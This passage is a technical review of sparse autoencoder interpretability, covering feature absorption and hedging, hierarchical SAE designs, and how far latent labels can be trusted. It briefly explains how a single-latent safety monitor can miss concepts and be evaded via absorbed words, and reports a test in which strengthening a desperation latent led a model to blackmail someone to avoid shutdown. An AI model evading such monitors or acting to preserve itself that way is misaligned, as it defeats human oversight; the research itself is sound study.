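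1. The encoder computes the activity of every latent once, as in a standard SAE.
2. The decoder reconstructs the activation from the first 2,048 latents alone, then from the first 6,144, and so on up to the full dictionary.
3. The loss adds up the squared errors of all five reconstructions:

$$L = \sum_{m} \lVert x - \hat{x}_m \rVert_2^2$$

Here x̂_m is the reconstruction from the first m latents. In versions with an activity penalty, the loss also penalizes the active latents in each nested dictionary separately.

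The earliest latents contribute to all five reconstructions, so they reduce the loss most by representing common, general features. To see why this discourages absorption, suppose the small dictionary has only a "starts with S" latent and the full dictionary adds one for "short". With s and h as before, the loss on the word "short" is as follows.

| | Separate latents | Full absorption |
|---|---|---|
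| Squared error, small dictionary | 1 | 2 |
| Squared error, full dictionary | 0 | 0 |
| Activity, both dictionaries | 3 | 1.41 |
| Loss when λ = 0.1 | 1.30 | 2.14 |

If the "starts with S" latent is inactive on "short", the small dictionary reconstructs nothing. The lower activity offsets the resulting error only when λ is above 0.63.

The protection against absorption applies only when the child latent is in a later group than its parent. If the latents for "starts with S" and "short" are both among the first 2,048, every reconstruction can use both, and absorption improves sparsity as much as it does in a standard SAE. Choosing the dictionary sizes at random for each batch would sometimes separate such pairs, but Bussmann and colleagues got slightly better results on Gemma with fixed sizes.

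At an L0 of 40, a Matryoshka SAE had an absorption rate of 5%, compared with 49% for a BatchTopK SAE. It needed one latent per letter on average, rather than three. But it explained 70% of the variance in the activations instead of 72%, and took about 50% longer to train.

For a small model trained on children's stories, a standard SAE with 1,000 latents had a latent for female words that was inactive on "Lily", which had its own latent. A Matryoshka SAE with 25,000 latents also had a "Lily" latent, but its latent for female names stayed active on "Lily".

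### The opposite error

The small dictionaries inside a Matryoshka SAE have far fewer latents than the network has features, which leads to hedging, where a latent mixes in part of a feature that has no latent of its own. The amount is easy to calculate for a single latent. Let p be the share of inputs with the parent alone and q the share with both parent and child. The direction with the lowest squared error lies at an angle φ from s towards h, where

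$$\tan 2\varphi = \frac{2q}{p}$$

At the toy model's rates (20% and 5%), φ is about 13°, so the latent points along s + 0.24h. In *Feature Hedging*, a single-latent SAE trained at these rates learned almost the same mixture, with the child's component about a quarter as large as the parent's in both the encoder and the decoder.

| | Absorption | Hedging |
|---|---|---|
| Cause | Sparsity | Squared error, with too few latents |
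| "Starts with S" latent on "short" | Inactive | Active, more strongly than on "snake" |
| Its decoder direction | Correct | Includes part of "short" |
| Features affected | Nested ones | Any correlated ones |
| Effect of a larger dictionary | More absorption | Less hedging |

The label "starts with S" therefore needs no exception when the latent hedges, but steering a model with this latent also pushes it towards "short", as with the mixed probes in the previous section. When two features occur together less often than chance would predict, hedging makes the latent for one include a negative amount of the other. A higher sparsity penalty didn't prevent this in the toy model.

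To measure hedging in real SAEs, *Feature Hedging* adds 64 latents to a trained SAE and continues training with and without them. If the old latents were hedging, their decoder directions should shift more along the new latents' directions than along random ones. On Gemma 2 2B, the shift was much larger in SAEs with 4,096 latents or fewer, but it was still above zero at 65,536. In one test with a single added latent, the new latent responded to style sheets in web pages. The old latent that lost the most along the new latent's direction responded to "rel", an HTML attribute used to link style sheets.

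In a Matryoshka SAE, a parent latent in a small dictionary stays active when its children are active, but takes on some of their directions. Hedging adds a positive amount of the child to the parent's encoder, and absorption adds a negative amount. *Feature Hedging* therefore proposes weighting each nested dictionary's loss so that the two errors cancel. In a toy model with one parent and three children, a weight of zero on the small dictionary gave ordinary absorption, a very large weight gave hedging, and a weight of 0.25 gave nearly perfect latents.

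On Gemma 2 2B, the best compromise gave each dictionary about 0.75 times the weight of the next larger one. This improved on both standard and ordinary Matryoshka SAEs in three tests and kept absorption low. But different weights did best on two tests that should measure the same thing. The paper also shows that one weight can't always balance the errors for every parent feature, because the right weight depends on how often each child feature occurs, which differs between families of features.

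### Changing the encoder

An absorbed "starts with S" latent adds s to the reconstruction but reads the activation along s − h. An obvious remedy is to tie the weights, so that each latent reads and writes along the same direction. A latent with direction s then has to respond to "short".

In the toy model with four features, tying the weights was enough to recover all four exactly. Tied weights also worked with ten features in nine dimensions, but the reconstruction was no longer perfect. An encoder with tied weights can't cancel interference between overlapping directions, whereas the probes in the previous section could.

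Tied weights don't always prevent exclusion either. Two latents with directions (s − h)/√2 and (s + h)/√2 reconstruct both "snake" and "short" exactly, with a total activity of 1.41 on each. The first is inactive on "short", because (s − h)·(s + h) = 0. Separate latents for s and h have a total activity of 1 on "snake" and 2 on "short", which gives a lower average at the toy model's rates. The tilted pair has the lower average once more than about 41% of the parent's cases include the child. Tying also doesn't prevent hedging, which changes the encoder and decoder in the same way.

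Matching pursuit SAEs, introduced in *From Flat to Hierarchical* (Costa, Fel and colleagues, 2025), replace the one-step encoder with a sequence of choices. The encoder finds the latent whose direction best matches the activation, subtracts that latent's contribution, and finds the best match for what remains:

$$i_t = \arg\max_i \; d_i \cdot r_{t-1}, \qquad r_t = r_{t-1} - (d_{i_t}\cdot r_{t-1})\,d_{i_t}$$

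Here r is the remainder, which starts as the activation minus the learned offset, and d is a decoder direction of length 1. Each remainder is perpendicular to the direction just removed, so the next latent has to capture something the last one did not. Ideally, the encoder picks a strong, broad feature first and then a narrower one that refines it.

An encoder can choose latents one at a time, fitting each to what the earlier ones left over, but this order can produce absorption. Suppose the activation for "short" is s + h, where s is the direction for "starts with S" and h is the rest. If the dictionary has latents along s and h, the encoder uses both. If it has latents along s and s + h, the encoder chooses s + h first because it is the best match. Nothing remains after the subtraction, so the encoder doesn't use the "starts with S" latent.

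On artificial data with a known hierarchy, a matching pursuit SAE recovered the structure better than standard and Matryoshka SAEs. However, *Tree SAE* compared four types of SAE on a real model, GPT-2 small, and found that matching pursuit gave the best reconstruction but had more absorption and splitting than a plain TopK SAE. Its latents were also harder to interpret.

### Penalising latents that resemble each other

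An absorbing latent points partly in its parent's direction, so another approach is to penalise similar latents. The C²R method of Jin and colleagues adds the following term to the loss:

$$L_{C^2R} = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} \rho_i^2\,\big(\lVert Z_i\rVert_2 + \lVert Z_{j(i)}\rVert_2\big)$$

For each latent i of the k latents, j(i) is the other latent with the most similar decoder direction, and ρ is the cosine between the two directions, or zero if negative. Z contains a latent's activities across a batch of inputs, and the norm is the square root of the sum of their squares.

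Taking the norm across inputs can reverse the usual preference for absorption. For example, a set of 100 inputs might include 20 with only the parent feature and 5 with both features.

| | Separate latents | Full absorption |
|---|---|---|
| Total activity | 30 | 27.1 |
| Sum of the two norms | 7.24 | 7.63 |

The standard penalty favours absorption. The sum of norms favours separate latents over full absorption, but it is lowest, at 7.07, when absorption is one third complete. Jin and colleagues' mathematical guarantee also leaves some absorption possible, since it covers only absorption above a threshold. This threshold is about 10% for the median pair in their SAEs, and 88% of the absorbing pairs they checked were above it. The factor ρ² is needed to discourage the remaining absorption, because it becomes zero only when the directions are perpendicular.

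Jin and colleagues compared C²R with OrtSAE, an earlier design that penalises similar decoder directions regardless of activity across the batch. They trained each SAE on Gemma 2 2B five times, with an L0 of 100. The output score is 1 if replacing the model's activations with the reconstruction leaves its predictions unchanged.

| SAE | Absorption (95% interval) | Output score |
|---|---|---|
| BatchTopK | 19.1% (± 2.4) | 0.962 |
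| OrtSAE | 8.2% (± 2.0) | 0.962 |
| C²R | 6.6% (± 1.9) | 0.963 |
| Matryoshka | 3.6% (± 0.7) | 0.960 |

C²R removed about two thirds of the absorption without worsening reconstruction and with little extra training time. The intervals for C²R and OrtSAE overlap, so most of the benefit may come from keeping the latents' directions apart. On Llama 3 8B, absorption fell from 14.7% to 4.1% with C²R and to 3.5% with a Matryoshka SAE. When a network's own features have similar directions, the penalty in C²R and OrtSAE could push the latents away from those features.

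*MetaSAEs* (Levinson, 2026) penalises a less direct kind of resemblance. It trains a meta-SAE alongside the main SAE and adds a penalty to the main SAE's loss for every decoder direction that the meta-SAE can rebuild easily. Leask and colleagues instead used a meta-SAE to decompose latents that had already been trained.

On GPT-2 large, reconstruction error rose by 9.3%. Replacing the real activations with the reconstruction raised the model's prediction loss by 3.1%, compared with 2.5% for a standard SAE. But pairs of latents were 7.5% less strongly correlated on average, and automatic descriptions of the latents became slightly more accurate.

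Levinson didn't measure absorption, and weaker correlations don't show that it fell. In the toy model, the parent and child latents have a correlation of 0.40 when they are separate and −0.11 under full absorption, so absorption would improve Levinson's score. The penalty might still discourage absorption, since a meta-SAE can partly rebuild s + h from s. Levinson's examples are mostly of splitting. For instance, one latent for the word "let" became separate latents for suggestions ("let's go"), changes of topic ("let me now turn to") and permission.

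### Building the hierarchy into the dictionary

*Tree SAE* forces broad and narrow latents to fire together. It arranges latents in levels, assigns each child latent a parent from an earlier level, and sets the child's activity to zero whenever the parent is inactive. If "short" is a child of "starts with S", it can never fire in its parent's place. As in a Matryoshka SAE, the loss includes the reconstruction error from each level combined with the levels before it, so the parent has to be useful for reconstruction.

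A latent with the wrong parent may never activate, so during training the method moves inactive children to parents that are often active or leave large errors. On GPT-2 small, absorption was about as low as in a Matryoshka SAE, and reconstruction was better than in both Matryoshka and TopK SAEs. The main drawback was that more latents never activated.

A tree allows only one parent per latent, but "short" is also an adjective. If its parent is "starts with S", it could still absorb the direction for "adjective". The adaptive graph SAE of Shen, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *When Trees Are Not Enough*, lets a latent have no parents, one or several. It alternates between training the dictionary and working out the graph:

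1. For each latent, it looks for a set of parents that are usually all active when the latent is, and whose combined contribution resembles the latent's own. The set has to do better than smaller sets and other alternatives.
2. It keeps the relation only if the child improves the reconstruction beyond what its parents supply.
3. It splits the child's direction into parts along its parents' directions and a remainder, and returns the parents' parts to the parents.
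4. It adds latents where errors persist, then works out the whole graph again.

Step 3 directly reverses absorption. Suppose the "short" latent has the direction (s + h)/√2 and an activity of 1.41. The method moves an activity of 1 along s to the "starts with S" latent and leaves an activity of 1 along h. The reconstruction stays the same, and both latents are now active. However, a fully absorbed parent is never active with its child, so step 1 seems unlikely to identify it as the parent. When Shen and colleagues applied steps 1 to 3 once to a finished SAE, full absorption fell only from 39% to 28%.

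Complete training did better. The table shows results on Gemma 2 2B, including those for HSAE, another design with one parent per latent. A relation between parent and child counted as valid if it held on new text, the child added something beyond its parents, and a language model judged the parent's and child's descriptions to be related. The standard SAE has no built-in relations, so they were searched for after training.

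| SAE | Absorption | Variance explained | Valid relations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 51.4% | 66.8% | 40.6% |
| Matryoshka | 12.7% | 68.0% | 25.4% |
| HSAE | 10.2% | 66.5% | 51.1% |
| Tree SAE | 5.1% | 66.3% | 18.8% |
| Adaptive graph | 9.2% | 67.0% | 69.6% |

All the alternatives greatly reduced absorption and reconstructed about as well as the standard SAE. The Tree SAE had the least absorption, which Shen and colleagues attribute partly to its lower L0 (41 instead of about 50). This explanation is doubtful because absorption rose as L0 fell in the tests described earlier.

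### Does the hierarchy belong to the model?

The Tree SAE had the lowest absorption and the fewest valid relations, so firing together is not enough to make one latent the parent of another. *Tree SAE* gives examples of false parents. One latent responded to words about time, such as "today" and "morning", but was also faintly active whenever a latent for "Republican" and "Democrat" was active. Another was active on 20% of tokens and had no clear meaning, yet it covered nearly all the cases of many narrower latents.

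*Tree SAE* therefore adds a second condition. It trains a probe to detect when the child is active, and requires the decoder directions of both parent and child to be among the five closest to the probe's. Tree SAEs found far more valid pairs by this standard than Matryoshka, matching pursuit and TopK SAEs did. However, they found fewer than a search through an ordinary SAE when pairs were judged by the standard of Shen and colleagues. Each method did best by its own standard, so the apparent amount of hierarchy depends heavily on how a parent is defined.

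Shen and colleagues also tested their method on artificial data with 24 features, of which eight had no parents, eight had one and eight had two. The method found every feature's parents and rejected all 32 false relations prepared for the test. The Tree SAE and HSAE each found the parent of only two of the eight features that had one parent. This is good evidence that the method finds such structure where it exists, but the data followed the same rule the method looks for, that a child is active only when all its parents are. Shen and colleagues note that there is no reliable ground truth for a real language model.

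The tests on real activations don't settle whether the hierarchy comes from the network. A relation that holds on new text could reflect the text itself, since every labrador is a dog regardless of how the network uses that fact. A language model's rating of whether two descriptions are related is also based on the meanings of the words. But the method doesn't find a hierarchy everywhere, since about 65% of its latents had neither parents nor children.

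In one relation that Shen and colleagues describe in detail, the child latent responds to people who appeal a court decision. Its three parents respond to appeal courts, to words such as "appeal" and "appellant", and to parties in a lawsuit. All three parents were active on 442 of the child's 484 tokens, and the child was active on all but six of the tokens where the three parents were active together. The child is therefore almost exactly the combination of its parents, much like the "blue square" latent. It reduced the reconstruction error by about 6% of the total signal on those tokens, so it isn't entirely redundant, but the network need not have a separate feature for it.

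Interventions give more direct evidence about the model. Shen and colleagues ablated the main latent for each first letter, which changed the model's answer by an average of 3.9 logits with their SAE, compared with 3.2 with a standard one. We would expect a larger effect if the main latents had recovered some of the direction they lost to absorption. The result shows that the broad latents are more useful, but it doesn't test how parent and child latents relate.

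In *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, Martin-Linares and Ling (2026) also used the model's predictions to select latents. They trained a Matryoshka SAE on Gemma 2 2B and kept the smallest group of early latents that accounted for 90% of the estimated effect on the next-token loss. They then froze those latents' encoder directions, reset everything else and trained again. They ran seven rounds, and 197 latents were selected in both of the last two. These latents probably matter to Gemma's predictions, but freezing their encoder directions made it easier for them to reappear, and the procedure doesn't test whether any of them is another's parent.

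The best-supported parent feature is still "starts with S", and the evidence comes from ablation rather than from a hierarchical SAE. Chanin and colleagues showed that Gemma uses the S direction on "short", so a dictionary in which the "starts with S" and "short" latents are both active on that word describes the model more accurately than one with absorption. Few other parent features have been tested in a comparable way. The adjective experiment of Bolik and colleagues also suggests that fixing absorption leaves other problems, because Matryoshka SAEs lost about as many of a noun's latents as other types did.

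Researchers could test a proposed parent by removing its direction from the network's activations on inputs where only the child's latent had seemed to matter, then checking whether the model loses the broad property but keeps the narrow one. They could also train the same hierarchical SAE on a network with random weights, as Gerasimov and colleagues did with ordinary SAEs. Because such a network has learned nothing, any hierarchy found in it would have to come from the text or the SAE's training method.

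## What can be concluded from a single feature?

People who use SAEs usually know a latent only by its label, a short phrase such as "harmful requests". They use the label to infer that the concept is present when the latent is active, that it is absent when the latent is inactive, and that changing the latent's activity will change how the model handles the concept. The usual way of writing and checking labels mainly tests the first of these inferences.

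### How a latent gets its label

A dictionary has too many latents for people to label by hand, so researchers leave most of the work to language models. Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, describe the basic procedure:

1. Collect texts on which the latent is strongly active and others on which it is not.
2. Ask a language model what concept the strongly active texts share.
3. Ask a language model to mark which texts in a test sample contain that concept, and compare its marks with the latent's activity.

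The first two steps start from texts that activate the latent, so they give evidence about precision. Measuring recall requires texts chosen because they contain the concept, whether or not they activate the latent.

The third step could measure recall only if the sample contains enough texts where the concept occurs but the latent is inactive. Suppose a concept occurs in one text in 1,000 and its latent is inactive on 30% of those. A sample of 100 texts that activate the latent and 100 random texts then has a 97% chance of containing no missed cases. The label can therefore get a perfect score even though the latent misses 30% of the concept's cases.

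### Testing a latent on new texts

Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, define a latent's sensitivity as how often it is active on texts similar to those that activate it. To measure this, they gave a language model 15 short excerpts that activated the latent, asked for ten similar texts, and calculated the share of the new texts on which the latent was active. They left the latent's automatic label out of the instructions because including it made the new texts less likely to activate the latent. After reading samples, they think this happened because automatic labels are sometimes too general.

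They looked most closely at a Gemma Scope SAE with about a million latents, of which they tested 2,061. Most did well. Of the 1,347 whose labels scored at least 0.9 out of 1, only 82 (about 6%) were active on half or fewer of the new texts, including 23 that were active on a fifth or fewer. But the label scores were little help in predicting which latents these would be, since the correlation between label score and sensitivity was 0.24.

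A latent might also fail this test because the new texts were poor. Human judges checked for this by comparing new texts with a latent's original examples, without knowing where each text came from. They rated 79% of the texts that had failed to activate their latent as indistinguishable from the examples, compared with 83% of the texts that had activated it.

Sensitivity fell as dictionaries grew. In Gemma Scope SAEs, average sensitivity was between 0.92 and 0.94 with 65,000 latents and between 0.85 and 0.87 with a million, so the share of missed texts roughly doubled. Tian and colleagues found the same decline in seven types of SAE on two smaller collections. Sensitivity was also higher when more latents were active at once. Absorption is likewise worse in larger dictionaries and when fewer latents are active, but the test doesn't show whether another latent was active instead on the missed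 texts. Absorption may not be the only cause, because sensitivity also fell in larger Matryoshka SAEs, where absorption rises only slightly with size.

These averages describe fairly common and simple latents. Tian and colleagues excluded any latent with fewer than 15 examples in 2 million tokens, and any that often became inactive when they shortened its examples to about 20 tokens. This removed 51% of the latents in the SAEs with 65,000 latents and 79% in those with a million.

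A high score also doesn't justify a broad label. Suppose a latent labelled "harmful requests" is active only on requests about weapons. Its examples and the new texts would all concern weapons, so the latent could score 100% and still miss every request about fraud. Similarly, ten new words that start with S might not include "short".

### What activity and silence show

We can express the first two inferences as changes in odds. When a latent is active, the odds that the concept is present are multiplied by

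$$\frac{P(\text{active} \mid \text{concept})}{P(\text{active} \mid \text{no concept})}$$

and when it is inactive, by

$$\frac{P(\text{inactive} \mid \text{concept})}{P(\text{inactive} \mid \text{no concept})}$$

Suppose a latent is active on 70% of tokens with a concept and on 0.1% of tokens without it. Activity multiplies the odds that the concept is present by 700, while inactivity multiplies them by about 0.3. If the concept occurs on one token in 1,000, its probability rises to 41% when the latent is active and falls to 0.03% when it is inactive. Activity is therefore much stronger evidence than inactivity, but because the concept is rare, it is still more likely to be absent than present when the latent is active.

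Several findings weaken the inference that when a latent is active, what its label describes is present. Labels come mainly from a latent's strongest examples, and the latent may respond to other things when it is weakly active. When many latents can be active at once, first-letter latents also respond to unrelated words. A latent can also mean something different on text unlike the SAE's training data, as happened when Dorrell moved from English text to code. The strongest examples can also suggest too narrow a meaning. Smith (2024), in *The strong feature hypothesis could be wrong*, describes latents in a Pythia model that seemed to track whether a noun was singular or plural in the circuit under study, though many of their strongest examples suggested something more specific.

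A latent's inactivity has more possible explanations than its activation. A narrower latent may have absorbed the concept on that input, and Chanin and colleagues found such absorption in every SAE they tested. In a TopK SAE, which keeps only the k most active latents, other latents may have taken all k places. The dictionary may also split the concept among several latents or have no latent for it. Finding no active latent labelled *deception* is therefore weak evidence that a model isn't deceiving anyone, even if those labels are all accurate.

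### A monitor built from one latent

Suppose a company wants to detect a concept that occurs on 1,000 tokens in its records, and it uses a latent that is active on 700 of them and nowhere else. It then looks for latents that have absorbed the concept and finds a group that covers 200 of the remaining 300.

If about half of the tokens that activate these latents lack the concept, as in the first-letter test by Zhang, Lin and colleagues, the 200 extra detections come with about 200 false positives.

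| Monitor | Detected | Missed | False alarms | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main latent | 700 | 300 | 0 | 70% | 100% |
| Main and absorbing latents | 900 | 100 | 200 | 90% | 82% |

The group could also be large. If there are 300 missed tokens and each absorbing latent covers about 1% of them, as in the same test, covering 200 would take about 67 latents.

Absorption depends on the input, so a monitor that needs to detect a concept only once in a passage may still miss it. If a narrower latent always fires in place of the main one on a particular word, the main latent will miss that word all three times in a passage that uses it three times, and anyone who knew the word could use it to evade the monitor. If misses were instead independent, with a 30% chance at each token, the main latent would miss all three only 2.7% of the time (0.3³).

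### From the label to an intervention

Two latents with nearly the same label can have different effects. In Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026), Goel, Kauvar and Turner asked a model for the colour of grass and examined two latents of a cross-layer transcoder. Both were active on the word "green", responded most strongly to similar examples and directly promoted words for green. Suppressing one changed the answer from "Green" to "Red", while suppressing the other had no effect.

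The two latents differed in which later latents they connected to. The latent that mattered connected to latents for naming colours, including one that makes the model say "green". The other connected mostly to latents for hex codes, which represent colours as digits in computer code. When the researchers asked for the hex value of green, suppressing this second latent changed the model's answer from 00FF00 (green) to 0000FF (blue).

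They then collected ten groups of three to five latents that looked alike. In each group, only one latent could change the answer to a given prompt. A language model, Claude Opus 4.7, ranked the latents in each group by how likely each was to be that one. If the right latent ranked r out of n, the score was (r − 1)/(n − 1), so a perfect ranking scores 0 and random guessing averages 0.5.

| Information about each latent | Average score |
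|---|---|
| Strongest examples | 0.457 |
| Strongest examples and promoted words | 0.446 |
| Strongest examples and later latents | 0.381 |
| All three | 0.355 |

The examples from which labels usually come predicted effects little better than guessing. The groups were deliberately hard, so this doesn't mean that labels are generally useless for predicting effects, and Anthropic presents the results as preliminary. But people who audit a model often face the same kind of choice. In another test, Goel and colleagues looked at several latents related to desperation in Claude Haiku 4.5, using a scenario in which an AI could blackmail someone to avoid being shut down. The model normally recognised the test and refused. Only one of the latents made the model blackmail the person when strengthened. That latent connected to later latents about acting on desperation, while the others connected to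 latents about discussing it.

A latent that changes the answer on one prompt may have a different effect on another, as Hoang and colleagues found for most latents they tested. Removing a latent can also leave the answer unchanged because another latent supplies the same information, such as the first letter of "short".

### Checks before relying on a label

Someone who wants to use the "starts with S" latent can first compare it with a probe on ordinary text. Tokens where the probe responds but the latent does not are possible misses, though some may be the probe's errors, since a probe can pick up a correlated concept. The text should come from the setting where the latent will be used, because the latent and the probe could both behave differently on other text.

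The next step is to check each likely miss for narrower latents that supply the same direction. If p is the probe's direction, a latent with activity zᵢ and decoder direction dᵢ contributes zᵢ(dᵢ·p) along p. Ranking latents by this contribution works better than ranking them by direction alone, which could easily miss a latent like the one that took over on "short".

If only a few latents take over, the reader can write the exceptions into the label, as in "starts with S, except *short*", which turns the rule list into a partition. With dozens of exceptions, it is easier to treat the main latent and the absorbing ones as a family and add up what they supply. Adding up every latent in the dictionary gives

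$$\sum_i z_i\,(d_i \cdot p) = p \cdot (\hat{x} - b_{pre})$$

which is the probe's direction applied to the SAE's reconstruction, apart from a constant. A growing family therefore comes closer and closer to being a probe, while its description gets longer.

Before using a family of features to change the model's behaviour, researchers should remove its members together as well as separately, in case any one of them is enough to produce the behaviour. The test prompts need to include cases that activate each member. Removing random groups of features of the same size and similar activity would show how much of the damage is specific to the family.

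Most of these checks need a probe trained on labelled examples. Latents have shown no consistent advantage over probes, so someone who has trained a probe can often use it as the detector, and it is unclear what single latents are useful for.

### One true set of features

Early SAE researchers wanted more than useful detectors, as Anthropic's conjecture about an ideal set of features in *Towards monosemanticity* shows. Smith, who worked on SAEs at Google DeepMind, calls the most ambitious version of this idea the strong feature hypothesis. It holds that a network's whole computation consists of operations on features, each with its own direction and a meaning that people can understand in isolation. A complete catalogue of features would then fully describe the network. One proposed use of such a catalogue is checking that every feature is safe, an idea Smith traces to the toy-models paper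 by Elhage and colleagues, among others.

Smith accepts that networks represent many features as directions but doubts that everything in a network works this way. One reason is that the world has no obvious stock of simple concepts. If "dog" is one, it is unclear whether "greyhound" is another or only a variation of it. Another reason is that some parts of a computation may have no meaning in terms of the input. A program that repeats a step ten times needs a counter, and nobody could work out what the counter does from the texts on which its value is high, because its meaning depends on its role in the program.

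A network's behavior might also reflect knowledge that isn't represented anywhere in the network. Smith's example is AlphaZero, a chess program that chooses moves partly by searching through possible continuations. If it chooses a move because of a long search, there may be no single place that represents the reason. In the same way, a model could pursue a goal through many separate habits without having a feature for the goal, in which case even a perfect dictionary would contain no latent for it.

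One reader objected that current methods couldn't distinguish a false hypothesis from a true one whose features people can't understand. Smith replied that a structure with a clear function that didn't fit the hypothesis would count against it, and cited the circular features that Engels and colleagues found. Those features count against a version of the hypothesis in which every feature has one dimension, but someone could save the hypothesis by defining "feature" more loosely.

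In a later review of the essay, Smith wrote that "is wrong" would have been a better title than "could be wrong", but that SAEs remain useful for exploration. The original essay similarly distinguishes looking for examples of worrying behaviour, for which features may be enough, from guaranteeing that there are none. A guarantee requires inferring, for every feature at once, that what the feature represents is absent when the feature is inactive.

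### Discovery instead of detection

Peng and colleagues argue that SAEs are best at finding concepts that nobody thought to look for. They point out that the main negative results come from tasks in which researchers named the concept in advance. In a test by Wu and colleagues (2025) with 500 concepts, four other methods, including asking a language model, detected the concepts better than an SAE did. Prompting and fine-tuning were also better at steering than the SAE.

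In discovery, the result is the concept that a feature suggests. For example, Movva and colleagues trained an SAE on representations of texts such as news headlines, selected the latents that best predicted how much engagement a headline received, and used those latents' labels as hypotheses. This produced more statistically significant hypotheses than methods without an SAE, and people rated them as more helpful. Once researchers have a hypothesis, they can mark the concept in the headlines directly and no longer need the latent. Peng and colleagues consider an unreliable latent less harmful in discovery than in detection because later checks can catch its errors.

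A simple estimate supports them. If a concept is rare and its latent misses a random 30% of cases, the difference in engagement between active and inactive headlines stays about the same, but it rests on 70% as many active examples. The usual test statistic therefore falls to about √0.7, or 84%, of its full value, and most strong patterns would still be detectable. Absorption isn't random, however. If a "protest" latent is inactive on headlines about riots, and only riots affect engagement, the search could miss the pattern unless a latent for riots revealed it. Later checks wouldn't recover the missed pattern, because they only test hypotheses that the search has produced.

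Peng and colleagues acknowledge that some researchers consider acting on known concepts more important. One such task is monitoring a model for deception, where the missed cases matter directly.

### Changed priorities

Some of the teams that developed these methods have since moved away from the original goal. In December 2025, Nanda, Engels and colleagues announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that Google DeepMind's team had turned from ambitious reverse-engineering to problems it could work on directly, measuring progress by experiment. Lindsey (2026) described a similar change at Anthropic in *Interpretability team priorities update*. The Anthropic team had long aimed to understand models fully by decomposing them into interpretable components, but it now gives more weight to research that could help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months.

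Lindsey gives several reasons for the new work. Newer models do more of their reasoning without writing it down, so reading their output may reveal fewer problems. Recent incidents, including attacks on real computer systems, have created a need to find out why a model acted as it did. A full account of a model's mechanisms has also proved difficult to produce. The new work depends less on having a complete set of latents, but this is not a judgment about single latents.

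One alternative is to describe a whole activation at once, so that a reader doesn't have to combine the labels of separate latents. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one language model to turn an activation into a written description and another to rebuild the activation from the description. The training rewards accurate reconstruction but doesn't explicitly reward true descriptions, so a concept's absence from the text is again uncertain evidence that the activation lacks it.

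Other researchers have returned to the network's own neurons. Cammarata, in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, proposes as a working hypothesis that most neurons are understandable without a dictionary. A neuron is part of the network, so any exceptions in its behaviour can't come from how someone trained an SAE, but it still needs a label. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, chose neurons partly by the examples that activated them most strongly, then used them to detect harmful text. The neurons generally did better than keyword searches but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Tian and colleagues note that their sensitivity test would also work on neurons, given a threshold for when a neuron counts as active.
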